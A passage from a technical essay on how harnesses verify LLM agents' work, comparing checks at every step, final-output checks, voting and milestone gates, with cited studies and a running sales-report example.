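In the set with shorter logs, all three methods did worse than guessing. In the other set, accuracy fell as the logs grew longer and was close to zero for logs of more than 90 steps. Reading one step at a time is closest to a live check, because the model doesn't see later steps. But a single false alarm ends the search before it reaches the real error.

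A harness could trace an error with a binary search similar to repeated halving, but it can test saved states, whereas GPT-4o could only read the log. A rough location may also be enough to choose a checkpoint. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o came within five steps of the decisive error on 43% of the longer logs when it read each one whole.

The gap between these results and Fan and colleagues' 65.8% doesn't measure how much models have improved, because Fan and colleagues included successful runs, most of their runs were short, and the first error in a run is not always the decisive one. The models that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested are also old, but one of them, OpenAI's o1, is a reasoning model, and it found only 13.8% of the decisive errors in the longer logs.

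Models judge a step better when they have a description of a correct one. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, on agents that examined patient records to diagnose three abdominal diseases. Their verifier, GLEAN, looks up clinical guidelines and rates how well each step follows them. It then combines the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is right, calibrated on 100 labelled runs.

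Without a guideline, the judge's ratings did not reliably separate runs with a correct diagnosis from runs with a wrong one. More detailed guidelines helped considerably. Given one run of each kind, the smaller of two models scored the correct one higher 63% of the time with an empty guideline, 76% with a short summary and 86% with the full text.

GLEAN chooses the guideline according to the agent's final diagnosis, so a harness couldn't use it in this form while the agent was still undecided. Stopping a run because of a low early score can also interrupt correct work. In one of GLEAN's examples, the agent had correctly diagnosed diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The confidence score dropped to 50% at the physical examination, which didn't fit the guideline, and recovered with the laboratory results and a scan.

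### Whether training needs step labels

Training agents on final results alone would avoid the difficulty of labeling steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this can be enough under certain conditions. They use recorded runs that have only a total score, and fit a score for each step so that the step scores add up to the total. This is difficult because a developer wants to use the step scores to train a new agent, which will make different choices from the recorded one.

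Suppose the old agent picked one of two options at random at each of 16 steps, and the new agent always picks the first. Only one old run in 65,536 contains all the choices the new agent makes, so the recordings seem to say almost nothing about it. But each of those choices, taken separately, occurs in half of the old runs. Jia and colleagues show that the separate choices are what matters. If C is the largest factor by which the new agent makes any choice in any situation more often than the old one (here 2), H is the number of steps and N is the number of recorded runs, the error in predicting the new agent's average score grows no faster than

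H^(3/2) × √(C/N),

apart from a factor that depends on how many scoring rules the developer considers and how certain the result has to be. To keep the same guarantee for runs twice as long, the developer needs eight times as many recordings. That is a lot, but far less than if the number doubled with every extra step.

The example works only if the situation at each step doesn't depend on the earlier choices. If the situation includes the entire history, two runs are in the same situation only if their histories are identical, and C is 65,536 again. Jia and colleagues point this out for models that write text token by token, where each token becomes part of the history. An agent that carries its full conversation from step to step has the same problem, while one that receives only a table and a short note comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

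Even where Jia and colleagues' theorem holds, learning from step labels may take fewer examples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the advantage at a factor of 6.7 for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 for chains of 100. Both figures equal n / ln(n) for n steps, so the larger one was probably calculated from that formula rather than measured. The theorem allows for differences of this size.

Jia and colleagues also studied using repeated completion to reward an agent during training. They prove that rewarding the agent for how much each step changes its chance of success leads to the right behaviour, while rewarding it for its chance of success after each step can teach it the wrong behaviour. If merging by name lowers the chance of success from 70% to 30%, the agent should get a reward of −0.4 for that step, not 0.3.

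In experiments, information about steps helps most when combined with final results. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several searches. They used annotated source passages to reward the model for finding the right evidence.

| Training | Correct answers |
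|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Rewards for evidence only | 47.3% |
| Rewards for the final answer only | 57.7% |
| Both | 61.4% |

These findings and theorems concern training, and they don't settle whether to check during a run. At step 6 of this quarter's report, the result isn't known yet, and by the time it is, the clients may already have the report.

The theorem also guarantees accuracy only for predictions of average totals, not for the scores of individual steps. Jia and colleagues note that errors at different steps can cancel out. A fitted model could score the merge at step 6 much too high and the ranking at step 11 much too low, yet still predict the total correctly. A harness that relied on the score for step 6 would accept the faulty merge.

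### Finding the steps a verifier can judge

A developer can test whether a verifier can judge a step immediately by trying to complete the sentence "This step is right if …" using only the instructions and the records that exist when the step ends. If the developer has to use a word such as "useful" or "sensible", or refer to later events, a check at that point would be a prediction.

Xu, Pei and colleagues check only explicit objects, such as an equation, a citation, or a version of a program together with the record of its test run. Their verifiers compare each object with recorded evidence and ignore the rest of the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't change the verdict. The researchers used these checks for training, but similar checks can be made during a run. In *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), a study of questions about financial reports, a checker tests the agent's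 intermediate arithmetic and the origin of its citations without knowing the right answer.

In the sales report, the test separates two decisions that the agent makes in the same step:

| Work to judge | The step is right if … | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching orders (steps 1 to 3) | the number of orders matches the database's own count for the quarter | the query, the count and the quarter's dates |
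| Removing duplicates (step 5) | no order number repeats and no genuine order is missing | the tables before and after, and each region's number format |
| Converting currencies (step 6) | every amount equals the original multiplied by the right exchange rate | both tables and the rates |
| Merging products (step 6) | no condition yet, unless the client has defined a product | the client's request and the product catalogue |
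| Explaining growth (step 13) | every figure matches the table, but the explanation itself may be impossible to confirm | the text, the table and any source for the explanation |

Passing a check confirms only the condition in the table. The currency conversion can be perfect even if the duplicates are still there.

The harness can save the table from before the merge, along with the merge rule, so that the rule can be checked at step 11, when it first affects the report. A program can then list every product that combines lines with different prices or sizes, and someone can compare the list with the client's request. If the rule was wrong, the harness restores the saved table, and the agent redoes the merge and the work that depends on it.

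The verifier also needs the right context. GLEAN's results suggest that it should see the full text of any rule the step must follow, while the Who&When results suggest that it should not see the whole log. For most steps, it is reasonable to include the client's request, the relevant rules, the step's input and output, and any earlier decisions the step relies on. For example, if the client's first message asked to see all sizes together, the verifier should still see that message when it checks step 6.

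## Checking only the final output

One reason to leave all checking until the work is finished is that much of the evidence missing at step 6 exists by the time the agent is ready to send the sales report. A verifier can then see that the top-ranked filter was sold at two different prices, and can compare the report with the client's request and every saved table.

### The case for one check at the end

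The client wants a correct report and doesn't care how the agent produced it. The agent can remove duplicates with a database query, a spreadsheet or a script, before or after converting currencies, and a verifier that expects one particular sequence would reject some valid runs. A final check also ignores dead ends and mistakes that the agent has already repaired, which made up half of the errors in the earlier sample of logs. With one check instead of 16, a strict verifier has fewer chances to interrupt correct work. It can also often test finished work directly, by running a program or checking whether the regional totals add up.

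In its guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic concludes that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Test designers tend to require particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't expected. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks, although the check it recommends also covers whether the agent's steps were safe.

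Both are about evaluation, where developers test an agent on prepared tasks. The test designer can write a correct solution in advance and start every attempt in a clean environment, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Someone checking this quarter's sales report in live use has no correct solution to compare it with. Anthropic also checks part of the path. In its example of an agent that handles refunds, one grader requires the agent to have verified the customer's identity, which the refund's entry in the accounts wouldn't show.

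Checks on results can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. In a live run, a final check that strict would make the agent redo the whole task over a rounding difference.

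### Three forms and their prices

If a separate verifier rejects the finished work, the harness can start the run again. The agent can also check its own result before submitting it and fix any errors it finds. A third option is for the harness to have the agent complete several runs and then choose among the results.

The table compares the effort each kind of checking takes. It assumes that each step of the sales report takes one unit, that checking a finished report takes four, and that 79% of reports are right before any check. The separate verifier is the fairly good one from earlier, which accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of correct work. The self-checking figures are averages from command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where agents noticed 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they noticed.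 The table also assumes that a repair takes four units and that false alarms do no damage.

| Form | Cost per report | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 79% |
| Agent checks and repairs its own report | 21 | 85% |
| Separate verifier, restart after each rejection | 27 | 94% |
| Choice among three finished reports | 60 | at most 99% |

The last row uses so many units because n complete runs take about n times as many as one, here 48 before any checking. Its 99% is the chance that at least one of three independent runs is right, so the harness reaches it only if it always picks a correct run when there is one. If the verifier can accept or reject a single report, the harness can do the runs one at a time and stop at the first acceptance, after 1.3 runs on average. Doing all three makes sense if time is short, if the verifier can rank reports but can't judge one on its own, or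 if differences between the reports help it find mistakes.

Anthropic's guide distinguishes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Pass@3 is relevant only if something can recognize the successful attempt. Pass^3 should matter more to a client who receives one report each quarter, because every report needs to be right.

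### Whether agents can check their own results

In older systems, the final check was often missing or inadequate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reuses these categories, reports that 23.5% of failures were related to verification: 6.2% were from stopping too early, 8.2% from a missing or incomplete check, and 9.1% from a check that approved wrong output.

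These percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a check gives the wrong verdict. The runs used models such as GPT-4o, and the categories may not cover what goes wrong in current systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failure reports from GitHub projects and found that 63% of the failures were of types with no equivalent among the 14 categories.

Newer agents rarely skip checking their work. Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each run, they found the first point where the agent had a complete solution. They then replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the solution with the benchmark's own tests, to see whether the agent's first check had reached the right result. The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, although the harness hadn't told them to.

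| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-9B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution is right | 49% | 49% | 12% | 32% |
| First check exposes a wrong solution | 50% | 58% | 70% | 61% |
| Solution is right when the first check finds no error | 64% | 67% | 30% | 52% |
| Agent repairs an exposed error | 75% | 71% | 24% | 49% |
| Final solution is right | 79% | 78% | 27% | 57% |

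When the first check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it found no error, the solution was right only about half the time. The strongest models caught a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest one did, perhaps because they make fewer obvious mistakes.

The chance that a solution is right after it passes a check depends partly on how often solutions are right beforehand. On average, the first check passed 39% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by about 0.43. If 32% of solutions are right beforehand, a pass raises the chance that a solution is right to 52%. For the sales report, where 79% are right beforehand, the same check would raise it to 90%.

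The study may make agents' final checks look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues counted the first complete attempt as a solution even if the agent later called it preliminary, so some of the first checks were ordinary debugging. They also counted very narrow checks, such as confirming that a file existed, which was enough for a clean result whatever the file contained. For GPT-5.5, repairing errors exposed by the first check accounts for about 19 points of the 29-point gain between first and final solutions. Much of the rest presumably came from later checks.

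Self-checking is still well worth doing. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points after the first complete solution, without a second run. But these agents worked at a command line, where a compiler or a test often reports errors. In one example, a proof checker rejected a line of an agent's mathematical proof, and the agent corrected it. The sales report has no similar check to catch the duplicates.

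### Checking ten finished runs against the evidence

If a task has no such tests, comparing several finished runs can suggest what to check. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reports, spreadsheets, code and other office work from five benchmarks. A model completed each task ten times, then acted as the verifier without seeing reference answers or grading criteria.

VeriHarness checks individual claims, such as a revenue figure, in three stages:

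- One copy of the model looks for claims on which the ten runs differ, and consults the source files to find out which version is right.
- Another copy looks for errors in claims that all ten runs share, and for requirements that all ten overlooked.
- A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best run and, in the full version, corrects it.

Suppose two runs take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million dollars, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. The first copy finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second finds that the amount is in euros, not dollars as all three runs had it. None of the runs gave the corrected answer, 120 million euros.

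The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks, out of 100. The benchmarks score work differently, and some give partial credit, so these aren't percentages of correct reports.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten runs | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Kwok and colleagues' method | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Verifier with the same tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
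| VeriHarness, choosing a run | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting helped very little, probably because the model often makes the same mistake in every run. Zhang, Han and colleagues analyzed Opus 4.8 more closely on one benchmark and found that when all ten runs agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the runs disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Choosing a run therefore gained 6.1 points on tasks where the runs disagreed and only 0.6 where they agreed.

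Checking with VeriHarness costs $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Opus 4.8, or about three times as much if the model also corrects the chosen run. Without the caching discount, checking alone would cost $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Opus.

The ten runs cost far more. Zhang, Han and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 runs, or roughly $4 each, so the ten runs for a task cost around $40 on average. All the methods in the table except the first use the same ten runs, so the comparison between them is fair. But a developer who currently does one run would pay more than ten times as much for a gain of about six points. The study doesn't test whether the same money would achieve more if spent on checks during a single run. Zou and colleagues made that kind of comparison for coding agents, which a later section covers.

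### Right results from faulty work

A final check can approve a report that the agent produced badly. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a model judge to look for local errors in 1,828 runs by multi-agent systems. These were errors that didn't decide the outcome on their own, such as an invented detail or a click on the wrong link. They found at least one in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones.

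The table shows what became of the 225 errors in successful runs.

| What happened | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect, an automatic retry, luck or similar | 77 | 34% |
| Nobody repaired it, and later work carried it forward | 51 | 23% |
| A managing agent changed the plan | 36 | 16% |
| The agent corrected it | 34 | 15% |
| The agent found another way | 23 | 10% |
| Another agent repaired it | 4 | 2% |

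Two people reviewed a sample of the judge's findings, and both accepted 64 of 73. They also found 21 errors that the judge had missed, so the true share of runs with an error is probably higher. But the definition of an error is broad and includes failed tool calls and unnecessary actions.

These results support both sides of the argument. Most of the errors in successful runs were harmless or were dealt with, so a verifier that stopped the agent at each one would have wasted effort. But almost a quarter of the errors were still there at the end, even though the result was right. For example, if the agent merges products by name in a quarter when no two products share a name, the ranking is correct, but it will be wrong if the distributor reuses the script next quarter after adding a second filter with the same name as the first.

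Whether the final check should cover the agent's method depends on what the distributor will do with the work. For a single report, a correct result is enough. If the distributor will reuse the method, the method is part of what the agent produced, and the check should cover it. The check should also cover any rules about how the agent works, such as not opening customers' private files. The report alone wouldn't show the method or whether the agent followed the rules, but a verifier can check both at the end by reading the record of the run, if the harness kept it.

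### Finding the fault and repairing it

Rejecting the final output doesn't show where the agent went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, notes that faulty runs often finish without an error message. The model judges that reviewed the results often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed about the kind of failure.

A verifier that checks individual claims can give the agent more information about what went wrong. If it reports that the growth figure for the northern region doesn't match the database, the agent can trace the problem from that figure back to the duplicates. Correcting the chosen run in this way added about two points to VeriHarness's scores. The harness can also search the saved states by halving, as described earlier, instead of restarting the run.

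Huang and colleagues tested whether repairing one error is enough to save a failed run. They restored the state just before the error, replaced the faulty step with a corrected one and let the agents continue. For comparison, they resumed from the same point with the original step unchanged. They did this for seven combinations of agents and tasks, each with 50 failed runs.

In four combinations, the repair raised the share of failed runs that succeeded by 23 to 46 percentage points compared with resuming alone. For one system that answered multiple-choice questions, for instance, the share rose from 1% to 47%. The repair had no clear benefit in the other three combinations. In two of them, web research and general assistant tasks, under 10% of the failed runs succeeded even after a repair. Repairing a single error may therefore help least on the long tasks for which developers most want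 to avoid a full restart. The study may also overstate the benefit. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections and was probably more capable than the models in the runs, so some corrections may have supplied knowledge that the agents lacked.

The final output is harder to check when it is large. A person can check a one-page summary line by line, but not a workbook with 40,000 formulas. Checking more claims also makes a false alarm more likely. If a report contains 200 claims and the verifier wrongly disputes 1% of correct ones, independently each time, it will dispute at least one claim in 87% of reports that have no errors.

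VeriHarness reduces the work by starting with the claims on which runs differ, but this doesn't reveal errors that all runs share. On one benchmark, in about 70% of the shared errors it failed to correct, it had tested an earlier, correct result while the mistake was in a later step. In the sales report, this would be like confirming the total sales but missing that the growth figure compares the wrong quarters.

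A written list of typical mistakes gives the verifier more places to look. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave their verifier, VeriHarness, 18 short guides, for example on how to check a growth rate or a file with several versions. Without them, it scored about two points lower on average. The model then extended the guides after studying tasks on which it had failed, which added 6.8 points on new tasks from one benchmark and 3.7 on another. On both benchmarks, it learned that repeating a calculation and getting the same answer as earlier runs doesn't confirm that the answer is right. The model needed graded examples to learn such lessons, so a developer has to collect some failed reports and establish what was wrong with them.

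### When one check is enough

Checking only at the end works best when a full restart is quick and inexpensive, and either the agent is reliable or the run is short. By the earlier calculation, the 16-step sales report can meet these conditions, but a 100-step run with frequent errors cannot. The conditions can be looser if the agent can repair finished work, but the developer should measure how often repairs succeed. The agents in Luo and colleagues' study failed to repair about half of the errors they had found.

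The errors also have to be visible in the final output. The distributor can make them visible by having the agent deliver the merged order table and the number of orders in each regional database with the report. A program can then count repeated orders and check whether genuine ones are missing. If the agent delivers only the text and charts, even a careful verifier may find nothing wrong.

The verifier needs evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as a test, a source file or a count from the database. Asking the model to reread its report provides no new evidence, and neither does agreement among ten runs by the same model.

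Finally, nothing harmful must happen before the check. The sales report meets this condition because the agent works on copies of the data and the check comes before the email. If the agent also corrected order records in the live databases at step 5, a check before step 16 would come too late to prevent those changes.

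## Checking every step

To stop an agent from damaging live order records at step 5, the harness needs a check at step 5 or earlier. The most cautious design checks every step, so the agent never builds on work that hasn't passed. Developers do this in three ways, and each places a different requirement on the task.

The harness can have the agent *retry until accepted*, starting again from the same saved state after each rejection. This works only if the verifier passes correct work more often than wrong work and the agent's mistakes vary between attempts.

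With *voting*, the harness runs the same step through a model several times and uses the most common answer. This requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, but not a verifier. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

The harness can also *compare candidate actions*. The model proposes several actions, such as three different queries for removing duplicates, and a judge picks one before the harness executes anything. This works only if at least one proposal is good and the judge can rank them without seeing their results. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a process reward model to guide this kind of choice in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, but their candidates are lines of reasoning, not tool calls.

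### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a run of 1,048,575 steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, and MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

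MAKER gives every move to a new agent. Each agent is a single call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers. The agent receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent returns its move and the new position, and the harness passes both to the next agent.

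Several agents answer the same question, and the harness accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p. In the worst case all the wrong replies agree with each other, and the right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 0.1% per reply, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues found for replies of normal length.

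| Lead needed to win | Chance that a wrong answer wins a step | Chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rate on a sample of steps, then set the required lead at three votes. The run therefore took over three million replies, and it finished without a wrong move. This was a single run, but the number of undecided steps fell from round to round as the theory predicts.

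Voting remains practical for long runs. At an error rate of 0.1%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely, so a run 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to keep the same overall chance of error. For n steps, the total number of votes grows in proportion to n × ln(n), only slightly faster than the number of steps.

This depends on giving each agent one step. An agent that makes 100 moves has to get all of them right before its answer can match another correct answer, and most wrong answers don't match any other answer, so the harness has to keep collecting answers. With an error rate of 1% per move and the same lead, the formulas give a total cost 2.7 times as high for agents that make 100 moves each as for agents that make one, and about 23,000 times as high for agents that make 1,000.

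### Errors that agents share

The formula assumes that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Partly to bring its runs closer to this assumption, MAKER discards suspicious replies, meaning any that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. In Meyerson and colleagues' data, about 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. In one such reply, the agent misjudged the legal moves early on and went back and forth until it ran out of space.

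Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run would probably have one or two such steps. There were many more when the harness accepted long replies and used a program to repair bad formatting.

One step still needed 18 votes. The harness lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some agents read a list from the wrong end. They thought disk 14 was on top of a peg when it was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. They also wrote the new position in two different ways, so the harness counted their votes as two answers. The correct answer might have taken longer to win if they had all written the position the same way.

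A program with the rules coded in would have rejected that move immediately. A short program could also solve the entire puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure, and it is a fair test of that. But for a developer with a real task, voting is a poor way to handle any step that a program can check or perform exactly.

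Where no such program exists, voting still takes many calls. On the arithmetic chain described earlier, Zhao and colleagues also took the most common of 15 answers from GPT-6 Astra at each step. This got all 96 steps right across six chains, but it took 240 calls per chain, whereas checking every four steps and rolling back used the equivalent of about 25. The comparison favors rollback, because the figure of 25 leaves out a program that helped it. Still, Zhao and colleagues prove that under some conditions every voting scheme needs more votes per step as the run gets longer. With a perfect verifier, the number of attempts per step stays the same however long the run is.

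### When the plan has to be found

The Towers of Hanoi suited MAKER for three reasons. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so every step had one right answer and was about equally easy. The answers were short enough for a program to compare. The state was also tiny, since the next agent needed only the arrangement of 20 numbers on three pegs.

Parts of the sales report come close to this. At step 6, several agents could convert the currencies, and a program could compare their tables once the columns were in the same order. The harness could then pass the winning table on as a file. But at step 13, two correct paragraphs about growth will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but the vote would then depend on that model, which can be wrong.

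Voting also lowers accuracy when most agents share a misunderstanding. Suppose 60% of attempts at step 5 miss the duplicates because the region's order numbers look unfamiliar, and those attempts all produce the same table. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but if a table needs a three-vote lead to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time. The harness can't detect this from the result, because a wrong majority looks the same as a right one.

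If the plan is wrong, voting on each step only ensures that the agents carry it out faithfully. For example, if the plan tells them to merge products by name, they will all do so, and the two filters will end up as one product.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step on this problem with multiplication of long numbers, which is difficult for language models. Some agents proposed ways to split a calculation into two simpler ones and combine the results. Others compared the proposals and voted on which to use before the system acted on one. The system then split the parts again in the same way. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers.

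But there are only a few sensible ways to split a multiplication, all well known, and its result is a single number. Meyerson and colleagues say that for other tasks the system would have to handle an unknown number of steps, steps of unequal difficulty, and proposals that are equivalent but look different. They leave open whether every important task can be divided into steps this small.

### Sixteen linked mathematics problems

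Zhao and colleagues tested step checks on harder steps, though the steps were again predefined. They linked competition mathematics problems into chains of 16, where solving each problem after the first required the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 70 chains in several ways, solving either the whole chain in one call or one problem per call. For the one-problem calls, the harness sent it either the full history or only the earlier answer it needed. In one version, a verifier also accepted or rejected each solution.

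| How the model worked | Correct final answers, out of 70 | Chains with all 16 answers correct | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 65 | 64 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, full history, no verifier | 67 | 65 | 35,124 |
| One problem per call, needed answer only, with a verifier | 70 | 70 | 3,217 |

The perfect score is limited evidence for checking every step because it rests on very few chains. Checked runs and single calls had different outcomes on only five final answers. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences would favour the same method about 6% of the time. When all 16 answers have to be right, the methods differ on six chains, and all six would favour the same method about 3% of the time.

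In the checked runs, unlike the single calls, the model also worked on one problem at a time, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of checking. That requires runs that use the same short prompts with and without a verifier. Zhao and colleagues included unchecked runs of this kind, but their discussion of the results gives scores only for the three methods in the table. The closest alternative is the version with the full history and no verifier. It got three fewer final answers right than the checked version, a difference that would arise by chance about 25% of the time and may be due to the long history rather than the missing verifier.

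The low token count also comes from the short prompts. Sending only the needed answer cut the input to less than a tenth of what the full history required. In Zhao and colleagues' 30 development chains, caching narrowed the gap from a factor of 11 to about 3. A developer can shorten the prompts without checking anything, as long as the harness can identify which earlier results each step needs.

GPT-6 Astra was so reliable on these problems that a verifier had little to correct. The checked runs needed at least 1,120 checks, one for each problem. Even if the checks account for all five additional correct final answers, that is at least 224 checks per additional answer. This could be worthwhile when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, but on most tasks a developer would get more from a few well-placed checks.

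### Planning once or at every step

Many agents already check each step in a weak way, because the model reads each result before it chooses the next action. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this monitoring improves the outcome. They compared such an agent with one that writes a complete plan of tool calls, lets the harness carry it out, and replans only when a call fails, for instance because a search returns nothing.

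The tasks were roughly 3,000 questions that an agent answers by searching databases or Wikipedia. One example is whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. Four models attempted every question three times with each method. The table gives the range over five sets of questions, except for the last column, which covers only the Wikipedia questions.

| Model | Accuracy of step-by-step planning compared with planning once | Input tokens compared with planning once | Questions with an identical repeated call: planning once / step by step |
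|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −2 to +3 points | 1.4 to 3.2 times | 0.6% / 0.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | −2 to +1 points | 1.8 to 4.6 times | 6.3% / 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | −3 to +10 points | 1.3 to 3.7 times | 1.5% / 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −17 to −2 points | 1.9 to 4.7 times | 5.9% / 45.5% |

In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two methods were within four percentage points of each other. Step-by-step planning was clearly better in one combination and clearly worse in two. It always used more input tokens, mainly because the harness resends the tool descriptions and examples at every step. GPT-5 mini also produced more output when planning step by step, but the other three models produced less.

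Longer chains of dependent calls reduced accuracy with both methods, and step-by-step planning did not consistently limit the loss. Otani and colleagues also made the tools harder to use, for example by having the search return one document instead of ten. In most cases, this reduced accuracy by about the same amount with both methods, although constant monitoring might be expected to help most when calls often fail. Gemini 3 Flash lost much more accuracy when it planned step by step.

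In this study, the same model chose each action and read the result, with no separate verifier, so it could easily overlook its own mistakes. The questions were well defined, and the agents saw ten similar solved examples for each one, which probably made it easier to write a complete plan. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage when an agent has to explore before it knows what to do.

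Errors with no visible sign, such as the missed duplicates in the sales report, would not trigger a new plan, so a harness that plans once still needs to check the order table.

### How constant checking does harm

False rejects accumulate with the number of checks. Requiring several positive verdicts for each step reduces false accepts but makes false rejects more common. Zhao and colleagues' analysis of this trade-off can be used to estimate how many more attempts an agent needs to keep the total risk of failure constant when a run becomes twice as long. The agent needs about twice as many attempts in total with the fairly good verifier from the earlier calculation, and about ten times as many with the poor one.

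A false reject can also turn correct work into wrong work. Suppose two regions use the same order numbers for different orders. After step 5, a verifier finds repeated numbers and tells the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent deletes genuine orders to satisfy the verifier, and the table then passes. Rejecting the table without suggesting a fix would be safer here, because the agent would probably produce the same correct table again, and after a few rejections the harness would refer it to a person.

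Feedback also makes the history longer. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured this in agents with a planner and a verifier alongside the model that carried out the task. These agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls but used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, because planning and verification messages piled up in the history. In the worst 5% of one model's runs, repeated blocking and revising pushed the total to at least 355,000 tokens. These figures include the planning messages, so they overstate how much verification alone adds.

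The harness doesn't have to show the agent every verdict. If each check of the sales report adds a 250-token comment to the history, the agent reads 30,000 extra tokens over the run, or 22% more than the 136,000 calculated earlier. The agent doesn't need most of these comments, since an accepted step requires no response. MAKER's agents never see verdicts or losing answers, so these can't lengthen their prompts or lead them to repeat a mistake.

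Frequent feedback can also change how an agent works. When Gemini 3 Flash planned step by step and could see only one search result, it repeated an identical call on 67% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 14% when it planned once. In one run, it looked up a film director's occupations, got an error, and sent the same query again. When it had planned the whole task and a call failed, it moved on to a different part of the question and later came back with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to reconsider its approach when it has to write out the rest of the plan, and more likely to try the same thing again when asked only for the next step. A harness that retries each step until it is accepted makes the same narrow request after every rejection, so it should at least count identical attempts and return to an earlier checkpoint when they repeat.

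## Milestone gates with written acceptance criteria

A harness can avoid many of these interruptions by letting the agent finish a stage before checking its work. A *milestone gate* is a check that the work must pass before the next stage starts. The conditions for passing are *acceptance criteria*, which somebody writes down before the work begins.

The end of a stage is a good place to check because there is a finished artifact to test and its purpose is clear. In the sales report, for example, step 8 produces the merged order table, and the next stage needs that table to have one row per order, in one currency, with a client attached. Correct work often fails such criteria in the middle of a stage. After step 6, the amounts are in one currency but the orders have no clients yet, so a verifier that applied the gate's criteria then would reject a good table.

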